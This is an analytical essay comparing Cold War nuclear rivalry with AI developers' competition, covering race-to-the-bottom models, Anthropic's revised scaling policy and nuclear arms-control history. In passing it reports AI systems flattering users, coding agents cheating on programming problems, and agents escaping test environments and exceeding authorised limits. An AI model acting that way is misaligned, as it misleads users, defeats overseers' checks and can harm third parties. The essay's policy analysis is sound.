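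Readiness still took priority in some of these arguments. Eisenhower secretly gave certain commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. American missile submarines had no such locks until the 1990s. But the armed forces also began vetting everyone who handled the weapons, through the Personnel Reliability Program. In the Federation of American Scientists report, the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda calls the program sound in principle but acknowledges lapses.

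### Where the claim is right and where it is wrong

The table applies the four questions to each kind of norm.

| Norm | Was there a standard? | Lowered or refused? | Because of a rival? | Did the rival answer in kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not building the hydrogen bomb | Proposed | Refused | Yes | Yes |
| Not testing, 1958–61 | Yes, but not binding | Abandoned | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting people near tests | Yes | Often ignored | Partly | No |
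| Consent to experiments | Yes | Often ignored | Rarely | No |
| Safe production of plutonium | Yes | Lowered | Yes | No |
| Weapons safety | Yes, but loose until 1968 | Lowered, then raised | Yes | Mostly no |
| Not using nuclear weapons | Emerging | Eisenhower tried and failed | Yes | No |
| Control over use | Yes | Mostly raised | Partly | Yes, by raising it too |

The nuclear rivals therefore did race to the bottom in which weapons they built and tested. There was almost no such race in safety or in the treatment of patients, workers and neighbours, but only in the narrow sense that one country's bad conduct did not cause the other's. There was none in the use of nuclear weapons, where the norm against using them grew stronger.

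In these cases, safety tended to be worst when a government was behind or thought it was, which doesn't fit well with CNAS's idea that near-equality between rivals lowers standards. Mayak's worst years came when the Soviet Union had far fewer bombs than the United States, Nedelin's accident came while it was short of missiles, and the Americans began flying armed bombers when they feared they had fallen behind. Standards improved in the late 1960s, as the two sides became more equal. The pattern is only suggestive, since engineers had also learned from accidents by then, which was part of the reason for the improvement. But it implies that a country which pulls far ahead may be able to take more care while making its rival more reckless.

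### Rivalry, secrecy and what stopped the slide

One way to tell whether rivalry or secrecy caused a particular harm is to ask whether it would have happened without one of them. Without the Soviet Union, there would have been no Green Run and probably no airborne alert. Without secrecy, the plutonium injections could hardly have gone ahead, and the villagers on the Techa might have stopped drinking from it much sooner. American secrecy about testing in Nevada went further than the rivalry required. After Kodak complained that fallout had spoiled its film, the Atomic Energy Commission began to tell film manufacturers in advance where fallout might go. It did not give parents the same warning about milk, which carried radioactive iodine to children, even though the warning would have given the Soviet Union nothing it could use. In 1999 a review by the Institute of Medicine and the National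 Research Council estimated that fallout from Nevada would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer.

The race is partly to blame even for these cases, because rivalry gave officials an excuse for secrecy. They could classify an embarrassing document because the country had real secrets to protect. After the explosion at Mayak, both governments had reasons to keep quiet. The CIA learned of it within a few years and did not tell the public, possibly to avoid alarming Americans about their own reactors.

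Secrecy also helped to keep the rivals from lowering their standards in response to each other. A government can copy a rival's lower standard only if it knows about that standard, and neither side knew much about how the other treated its workers or stored its waste. However, each side could detect the other's hydrogen bomb explosions, and felt that it had to match them by building and testing its own bombs. But fallout from the tests crossed borders, which gave the rest of the world a reason to demand an end to them.

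State ownership also reduced the pressure to cut corners on safety, because neither government could lose customers to the other by spending an extra month on a safety switch. Leaders also wanted locks and guards for selfish reasons, since a weapon that a colonel could fire without permission threatened their power. Once each side could survive an attack and retaliate, getting a new weapon six months sooner mattered less, so both could be more careful.

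A few leaders could also change the rules for an entire arsenal, as Kennedy did when he ordered the locks for weapons in Europe. The same power let Khrushchev resume nuclear testing over the objections of a scientist who had helped build the Soviet bombs.

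## Whether AI developers lower their standards to keep up

AI developers compete for the same customers, investors and researchers, and can lose some of each to a rival by spending a month on testing, whereas a nuclear weapons laboratory had no customers to lose by taking more care. This makes a race to the bottom on standards easier to imagine in AI than in most of the nuclear programmes. It is harder to tell whether one is happening, because developers have softened some of their safety promises but have also sometimes slowed down voluntarily.

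### How a small lead squeezes out safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

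A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader's choice of safety then depends on what the rival would do:

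1. The leader chooses safety s. To beat it, the rival has to cut its own safety below s − Δ.
2. If the rival does that, it wins, and its project succeeds with a probability just under s − Δ. That is also what it can expect to gain.
3. If the rival lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s. The rival values that success at 1 − e, so it can expect s(1 − e).
4. The rival therefore undercuts the leader if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

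The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most min(1, Δ/e), which is complete safety if its lead, Δ, is at least e.

With enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the rival a reason to undercut it is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. With a lead of 0.6, that level rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 25 per cent. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 with a lead of only 0.2, the rival could win with a level just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.3 to the rival, compared with 0.1 for letting the leader win.

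Both teams would prefer complete safety, which would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.25 to 1 and the rival's from 0.05 to 0.2. But neither can achieve it alone, because a leader that takes more care would lose to a less careful rival. Lower enmity improves safety considerably. If e falls from 0.8 to 0.4, a lead of 0.2 is enough for a safety level of 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging.

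### The rival who is slightly behind

In that model a bigger lead always makes the race safer, which supports CNAS's case for pulling far ahead. A later paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), gives a more complicated answer. It models two states learning about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well.

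The danger comes from a state that is slightly behind, hates to lose, and has a technology that might just be good enough to win. Its only real chance is to use that technology before it is safe. The leader may then take more risks too, in order to finish before its rival causes a disaster. A state that is far behind has little chance of winning even if it is reckless, so it holds back, and one that has caught up can compete with a version it understands.

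A race therefore becomes more dangerous as the follower catches up if enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, and less dangerous if enmity is high and the follower is capable. Hatz's summary, that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, covers only the first case. The second fits the nuclear record better, since the Soviet Union was most careless when it was behind.

The second case may also describe China better than it describes any American company. Chinese developers are about seven months behind, and the American and Chinese governments distrust each other far more than OpenAI and Anthropic do. If the case does apply to China, export controls that keep it slightly behind but still in the race could create the most dangerous situation in the model. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that helping either the follower or the leader could reduce the risk then. They advise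 against drawing general rules from this, and think reducing enmity may work better than changing the size of the gap.

They also find, surprisingly, that safety research can increase the total risk. They call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster after fitting better brakes. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, neither state uses the technology until they are level, and then they choose a weaker version. If research brings that chance below about 17 per cent, both states use the most powerful version they have at every stage, so a slight improvement in safety leads to much more dangerous use.

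Something similar could happen with AI. A filter that blocks most requests for help with biological weapons might lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have kept back, and some requests would still get through. But this argument applies to small improvements. Further safety research reduces the risk once a technology is safe enough that everyone will use it anyway, or when enmity is so high that nobody was holding back.

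### What happens when rivals can see each other

Openness about progress in AI may make war less likely, as Kreps argued, but its effect on safety standards is less clear. Armstrong and colleagues calculated how the risk of disaster depends on what competing teams know about each other. The table applies their formulas to an enmity of 0.8. The teams' capabilities range from 0 to µ. By dropping all its precautions, a team can make up for the whole difference between the least and the most capable team if µ is 1, but only a third of it if µ is 3.

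| What the teams know | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 3 | 5 teams, µ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 38% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Only their own | 63% | 80% | 12% | 40% |
| Everybody's | 59% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

The risk is lowest in every column when teams don't know their own capabilities, because they can't tell when cutting corners would win the race. Real developers can hardly choose not to know this, though, so the useful comparison is between the last two rows. Seeing the rival's capability makes little difference to the risk when µ is 1, but doubles it when µ is 3 and there are two teams.

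Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that this depends heavily on one assumption. In the older model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and his co-authors allow for luck. They write the leader's chance of winning as

1 / (1 + exp(−m × margin))

where m measures how decisive a small margin is. If m is 6, a margin of 0.1 gives the leader a 65 per cent chance of winning. If m is 50, the same margin gives it more than 99 per cent.

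States that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only when a small lead is very decisive. In the case they illustrate, this happens when m, which measures how decisive a small lead is, rises above about 6. Below that, states are safer if they can see each other's capabilities.

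Small margins don't currently look decisive in AI. The top place on Epoch AI's index changes hands often, and the companies in second and third place still sell their models. On this evidence, openness should do more good than harm. That conclusion could change if developers came to believe that whoever built the first self-improving system would win everything, because they would then be in a race where even a small lead is decisive (a very high m).

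Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which carelessness by either the winner or the loser can cause a disaster. This is more realistic for AI, since several developers release powerful models at once. Each developer's safety then depends only partly on its own precautions, so it has less reason to take them. With an enmity of 0.8 and no information about capabilities, states choose 40 per cent less safety when both sides' precautions count equally than when only the winner's count.

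### Who pays for an accident, and whether caution takes time

All three models assume that a disaster is terrible for the competitor that causes it. Nuclear accidents did most of their damage in the country responsible, as the one at Mayak did. Stafford and colleagues tried a version of their model in which a disaster mainly hurts the state that causes it. Most of their results held, but states no longer had a reason to hurry to prevent a rival's accident. This may help explain why the nuclear powers so rarely responded to each other's poor safety by lowering their own safety standards.

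AI accidents, such as the escapes of AI agents in 2026, can hurt people who have no connection with the developer. The developer bears some of the harm through lost business, lawsuits or new regulation, but outsiders bear the rest.

Armstrong and colleagues give a disaster a value of 0 to the developer. If other people bear part of the harm, that value can be set at d instead. As long as the developer would still rather lose the race than cause a disaster, the highest safety level at which the leader can stay ahead then falls from Δ/e to (1 − d)Δ/e. With enmity (e) of 0.4, a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and d of 0.5, it falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Making developers pay for more of the harm would raise the safety level again.

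Another assumption in the models is that every precaution slows a competitor down. Many nuclear precautions, such as evacuating Rongelap before the Bravo test, would have taken almost no time, so rivalry is a poor explanation for omitting them. In AI, testing a model for another month or postponing a training run does take time, which the competitors are short of. But some AI precautions are less of a burden. Anthropic (2026) says it introduced its current filters against chemical and biological weapons at a reasonable cost.

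The assumption of a single prize fits least well. The Soviet Union came second and still became a nuclear power, and an AI developer that comes second still has customers. Most AI companies should therefore find losing to a careful competitor bearable, which makes e low. The models' predictions are more worrying for two hostile governments, or for companies whose leaders think the first superintelligence will be the only one.

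### The promise to pause

The best documented case of a developer lowering a standard is Anthropic's. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. Under the policy's "if–then" commitments, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as helping people make biological weapons. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures.

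Anthropic hoped this would start a "race to the top", in which competitors copied each other's safeguards, and to some extent it did. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such plans. Anthropic is judging its own influence here, but the order of events supports its account.

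Anthropic replaced the policy on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update so far. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also replaces the unconditional promise to pause with conditional promises about "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research. The table follows the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

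| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
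| A competitor is close and careless | Nothing definite, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

These promises closely follow Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. They are firmest where they are easiest to keep. In the last situation, where a race to the bottom would happen, Anthropic has left itself free to decide at the time. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate. It would have had this freedom anyway, and competitors can't rely on it as they could on a promise.

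Anthropic lowered its standard, in large part because of competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

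It also gave other reasons. Anthropic had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. Slower laboratory trials were out of date by the time they finished. The US government had shown little interest in regulation. Some safeguards that the old policy might have required were beyond any company acting alone. RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Even a developer with no competitors would have faced some of these difficulties.

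Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It lowered the standard because of what careless rivals might do, as competitors do in a race to the bottom. The argument is sound up to a point, since in the model, too, a careful leader who pauses loses to a less careful rival. But any developer that thinks itself more responsible than the others can use it, and most of them probably do. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in thezvi, includes complaints from the critic Nathan Calvin, who objects to another version of the argument, the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". If every developer believes that, they will all race to be first so that they can be careful later.

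The fourth question, whether rivals responded with similar changes, is hard to answer because some had made theirs earlier. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, noted in his chapter of the September 2025 RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. He cites DeepMind's policy from February 2025, OpenAI's from April and Anthropic's from May. Anthropic's 2026 change therefore went further in a direction all three had already taken.

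A clause like this does no harm until somebody uses it, and it may even discourage cheating, because a developer that relaxes its safeguards knows that the others can do the same. But it also removes any minimum standard. If three developers each promise to be as careful as the least careful of them, one lapse, or even a false rumour of one, would release all three from their promises.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some conclude no developer's safety promises can be trusted. That loss of trust could do more damage than the policy change itself. If AI developers are in a stag hunt, each will hold back only as long as it expects the others to, and promises are one of the few grounds they have for expecting that.

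A developer can weaken its promises without weakening its precautions. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had introduced in May 2025, and it must now also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review some of these reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says that in October the company met one of its safety goals almost three months early. The goal was to develop an in-house method of finding ways round its weapons filters that works at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set this goal and judged for itself whether it had met it, but the work goes beyond what a developer would do if it were simply lowering its standards to keep up.

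### Shorter tests and known faults

Brundage's main evidence is what developers do rather than what they promise. In earlier years, he writes, companies sometimes waited many months to release a finished model. By 2025, the reports developers published with their models typically described outside testing that lasted a few days to a few weeks.

Brundage concludes that competition is part of the reason AI companies have hurried their testing before release. If they had simply become quicker at testing, he argues, they should also have been fixing more of the known or easily discovered faults. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered its users, and users reported that Anthropic's coding agent and others like it cheated on programming problems.

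A rise in the number of faults in released models would be reasonable but inconclusive evidence that developers are lowering their standards to keep up. Newer models do more things for more people, so they can go wrong in more ways, and a company could test better every year and still release more faults. A company without rivals might also rush a launch to please its investors. Better evidence that competition was to blame would be a developer shortening its tests when a rival was about to launch and lengthening them when no rival was close.

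Brundage's second example is security. RAND researchers found that the leading developers were years away from protecting their models against capable state hackers, though the developers expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. Brundage also mentions reported thefts from OpenAI in 2023 and Google in 2024. This security gap is alarming, and competition probably widens it, because a company that waited for good security would fall behind. But developers never met the standard of protection against state hackers, so they have refused or postponed it rather than lowered it. The standard resembles the nuclear safety rules that governments adopted only after years of building weapons.

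### A customer that wanted fewer limits

Customers can also push standards down, but none of the three models includes one. Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Defense Department the same week it changed its policy in February 2026. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then announced it would treat the company as a risk to its supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said the agreement contained similar limits.

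In this dispute, Anthropic kept its standard under heavy pressure. Amodei lists it among stands that cost the company something, along with refusing to sell to companies based in China and strictly filtering questions about biology. Thezvi, who sets out this list beside Calvin's complaints, accepts that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

The dispute still shows how rivalry can weaken a standard even if no developer wants it to. The department could punish Anthropic and still get AI from other companies. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the department would have had to accept its terms, do without AI, or compel it by law. A buyer that can choose between several developers can reward the one with the fewest limits, which gives each developer a reason to set fewer limits than its rivals. Whether this happened depends on how OpenAI's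 limits work in practice, which is hard for outsiders to check.

Nuclear contractors worked to the government's standards and had no restrictions of their own to defend. AI developers set standards of their own in addition to any the government sets, and can lower them to keep up with competitors.

### The delays of 2026

By the end of 2026, some developers were slowing down. On November 30, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had put off training its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect its models better against theft and improve the methods that keep them in line with human values. It was moving more than 100 extra employees to this work, including some senior technical leaders, and said it had already found and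 fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the step as a pause in general releases. Other reports describe a delay to pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of building a model. The second description is more specific, and starting training later would normally delay the release too.

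Six weeks is not much time to prepare for a technology that Amodei compares to nuclear material, but a delay of that length could use up much of a company's lead. According to Mathur, Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, it was prepared to give up half that lead. Amodei put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, so the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. In February Anthropic had called it pointless to bind itself while its competitors rushed ahead, but nine months later it slowed down without waiting for them. Amodei said that no accident or security breach had prompted the decision.

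The delay may have cost less than it appears. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company's recently listed shares rose by 8 per cent on the day. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors don't always punish caution. HuffPost Greece adds that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

OpenAI had stopped some of its work earlier in the year, after incidents in which its agents escaped from their test environments. Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Reuters reported in September that it had shelved the planned release of a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. These decisions are weaker evidence of restraint between rivals, because a company whose software has attacked third parties has good reasons to stop even if it has no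 competitors. They do show that developers bear some of the harm from an accident, which also makes developers more careful in theoretical models of races.

In September, OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which is the clearest example of rivals raising their standards together. The developers' employees also pressed for restraint in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They have some power because a company that loses its best researchers to a more careful rival falls behind. Competition for researchers can therefore raise standards, just as competition for international approval strengthened the norm against using nuclear weapons.

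The table applies the four questions from the nuclear case to AI developers.

| Standard | Did it exist? | Lowered or refused? | Because of a rival? | Did rivals answer in kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to pause training | Yes | Lowered by Anthropic | Largely | Unclear, as others already had escape clauses |
| Long tests before release | As a habit | Lowered | Partly | Perhaps |
| Security against state hackers | As a recommendation | Not met | Partly | Unclear |
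| Limits on military use | Yes | Kept by Anthropic | Pressure came from a customer | OpenAI says it has similar limits |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | No, until 2026 | Raised | Partly | Yes, by promising the same |

### Telling a spiral from ordinary pressure

Companies cut corners for many reasons unrelated to their rivals' standards, such as launch dates, budgets and impatient investors. In a race to the bottom, one company's lower standards cause its rivals to lower theirs. The evidence on AI doesn't yet establish that this is happening.

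The timing of cuts to testing would help show whether developers are lowering their standards in response to each other. Suppose one developer tests its models for six weeks and another for five. If the first cuts to four weeks after losing a launch to the second, the second then cuts to three, and the first cuts again to two, they are in a spiral. If both go from about six weeks to three in the same season because someone has invented a faster way to test, they are responding to the new method rather than to each other. Developers already publish some information about how long outsiders had to test each model. If they all gave exact dates, anyone could see who cut first.

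It would also help to know which precautions developers drop. Competition gives them a reason to drop those that take time, such as long tests or delays to training runs. If they also neglect precautions that take almost no time or money, carelessness or secrecy is a more likely explanation, as it was when American officials warned film manufacturers, but not parents, about fallout.

A developer that cuts corners because of a rival should also raise its standards again once it is well ahead or the rival becomes more careful, whereas one that does so to save money would keep its standards low. Anthropic has in effect promised to raise its standards when competitive pressure eases. Its promise would be easier to check if it said how large a lead it considers significant, and if any developer that relaxed a safeguard under an escape clause had to name the competitor and the missing safeguard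 that justified doing so.

Anthropic's delay is a small test of how its rivals respond to restraint. If they use the six weeks to bring launches forward or shorten their tests, other developers will learn that slowing down alone puts a developer at a disadvantage. If they keep to their schedules, or spend some of the time on their own security, the case for dropping the promise to pause will look weaker than it did in February. A single delay can't settle the question, since launches slip for many reasons, but nobody could observe even this much about how Hanford and Mayak responded to each other.

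## What made nuclear rivals accept limits, and whether AI rivals could

A developer that slows down alone has to hope that its rivals won't take advantage. Rivals who accept limits together can check on each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did from 1963. Their first attempt to agree on limits, in 1946, failed even though the shock of Hiroshima was fresh and governments were willing to consider bold plans.

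### The plan to own the atom

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee on atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants, with David Lilienthal as chairman and Oppenheimer as the physicist. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), or the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, rejected the obvious solution of banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to enforce the ban.

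Making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant's owners intended. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check the workers as well as the instruments. Good scientists would not want such dreary work. Inspectors would also fall behind the engineers they were watching, and would not know how to look for a factory that used a principle they had never heard of.

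The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or run everything dangerous, including uranium mines, enrichment plants and large reactors. It would also do all research on atomic explosives, so it would always know more than anyone trying to cheat. Countries and companies could run small research reactors, and later power stations, under licence. The authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, treated to make it harder to use in a bomb.

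A chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, explains how giving an international authority the sole right to mine uranium would simplify inspection. Any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The report's consultants thought inspectors would find it much easier to spot a forbidden mine or plant than to catch someone misusing a lawful one. They also wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no country would have a large head start if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil.

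The plan relied on nobody being able to make a bomb without uranium. The consultants did not expect anyone to sustain fusion on Earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen device six years later. Control of uranium would still have covered hydrogen bombs, because they need an atomic bomb to set them off.

The United States would share its knowledge in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten an industrial country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. The report left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

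### Why Moscow refused

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a veteran adviser to presidents, to present the American plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it. His one major change, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, was to call for swift and certain penalties for violations. The consultants had left out punishment because they did not want to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union.

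In his speech of June 14, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he insisted that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the agreement. He argued that a country which seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the control system was working. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates applauded the speech and then privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

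Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the same steps in the opposite order. According to a newspaper report of that week, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, countries would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violations. They would consider how to make sure everyone complied only after that. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans had greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

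Each side's plan required the other to take the main risk first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to uranium surveyors and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If the United States had then backed out, the Soviet Union would have lost its secrecy and several years' work. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the American offer as intrusive inspections in return for "a pinky promise" to disarm eventually. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months, while the Soviet Union could have continued its bomb project in secret.

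Even if every country had kept to the American plan, the Americans would still have been the only people who had built a bomb. The consultants intended this, and one of their criteria was that a country such as the United States should still be secure relative to any other if the plan failed.

In *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, the historian David Holloway uses documents from Stalin's files to describe Moscow's side. In October the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. But a Soviet scientific adviser had warned Molotov that Moscow seemed to oppose all verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted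 for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further.

The unequal terms gave Stalin a good reason to refuse the plan, but he would probably have refused equal ones too. He had started his crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The United States was no more flexible, because it was bringing its soldiers home from Europe and relied on the bomb to balance the Soviet army. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

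### Three limits that rivals accepted

Later negotiators asked for much less. The table shows the three main bargains of the next quarter-century.

| Agreement | What it limited | How countries checked | What Washington gained | What Moscow gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Air samples, seismometers and satellites | Less fallout, and a brake on Soviet tests of very large bombs | Less fallout, and no foreign inspectors |
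| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The number of nuclear-armed countries | International inspectors | Fewer nuclear powers | A promise that West Germany would not build a bomb |
| Strategic arms limits, 1972 | Long-range missile launchers and missile defences | Satellites | A halt to the growth in Soviet launchers | Recognition as an equal, and limits on American missile defences |

The test ban began as an attempt to stop all testing. From a distance, instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union was offering two or three. The negotiators then left out underground tests. A test in the air releases radioactive debris that other countries can collect, as the Americans had done in 1949, so a ban on those tests did not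 require inspectors. The treaty did much more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race. Both sides went on testing underground, and the United States held more tests after the treaty than before it.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed to forgo them and accept inspection by the IAEA in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Eoin McNamara notes that such a framework took about 25 years to negotiate and put into effect after the first bombs.

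The inspectors work like auditors. A plant declares how much uranium and plutonium it has received, shipped and kept. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras, and look for anything missing. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. The consultants of 1946 thought that inspection could not work while countries owned the dangerous plants, but the treaty let countries own them and relied on inspection anyway. Inspection failed badly in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme until 1991 while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the agency later obtained wider powers. But no country is known to have secretly built a bomb from material under the agency's continuous inspection.

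In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their land-based long-range missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 American and about 1,600 Soviet, and also limited those on submarines. The United States accepted the smaller number because it had more bombers and was fitting several warheads to each missile. A separate treaty limited each side to two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors each, and the two sides later reduced this to one site. They limited defences because a country that could shoot down the missiles its rival had left after a first strike might be tempted to strike first, and the rival would build more missiles to get through.

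Satellites could count missile silos, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide what they were monitoring. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The agreement did not limit warheads, and both sides added thousands. The campaign group ControlAI accepts in *Cold War to Code War* that these agreements did little to reduce arsenals, but says they prepared the way for treaties that did. The superpowers first agreed to regular inspections of each other's missile bases in 1987, when they abolished a whole class of missiles.

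The last treaty in this series, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. That September, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia were all upgrading their arsenals, and warned of a more dangerous era without new restraints.

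### Which conditions mattered

Five conditions often appear in explanations of why the rivals accepted limits. The table compares the plan that failed with the three that succeeded.

| Condition | 1946 plan | 1963 test ban | 1968 treaty | 1972 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible shock | Hiroshima | Cuban missile crisis and fallout | China's first bomb, in 1964 | None as large |
| Mutual vulnerability | No | Yes, though unequal | Yes, between the superpowers | Yes |
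| Something to count or detect | Only with inspectors inside | Yes, from abroad | Only with inspectors inside | Yes, by satellite |
| State ownership | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Rough parity | No | No | Approaching, between the superpowers | Yes |

A shock was not enough to produce limits, since the largest one came before the plan that failed. Parity was not always necessary either, because the United States was far ahead in warheads when it signed the test ban. Parity mattered more in 1972, when negotiators were setting numerical limits for each side.

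Of the explanations for why nuclear rivals accepted limits, mutual vulnerability fits the record best. Once each side could destroy the other, extra weapons added less safety, so each side lost less by giving some up. Mutual vulnerability also gave the superpowers a common interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. But the record is short, and the same two governments dominated all four negotiations.

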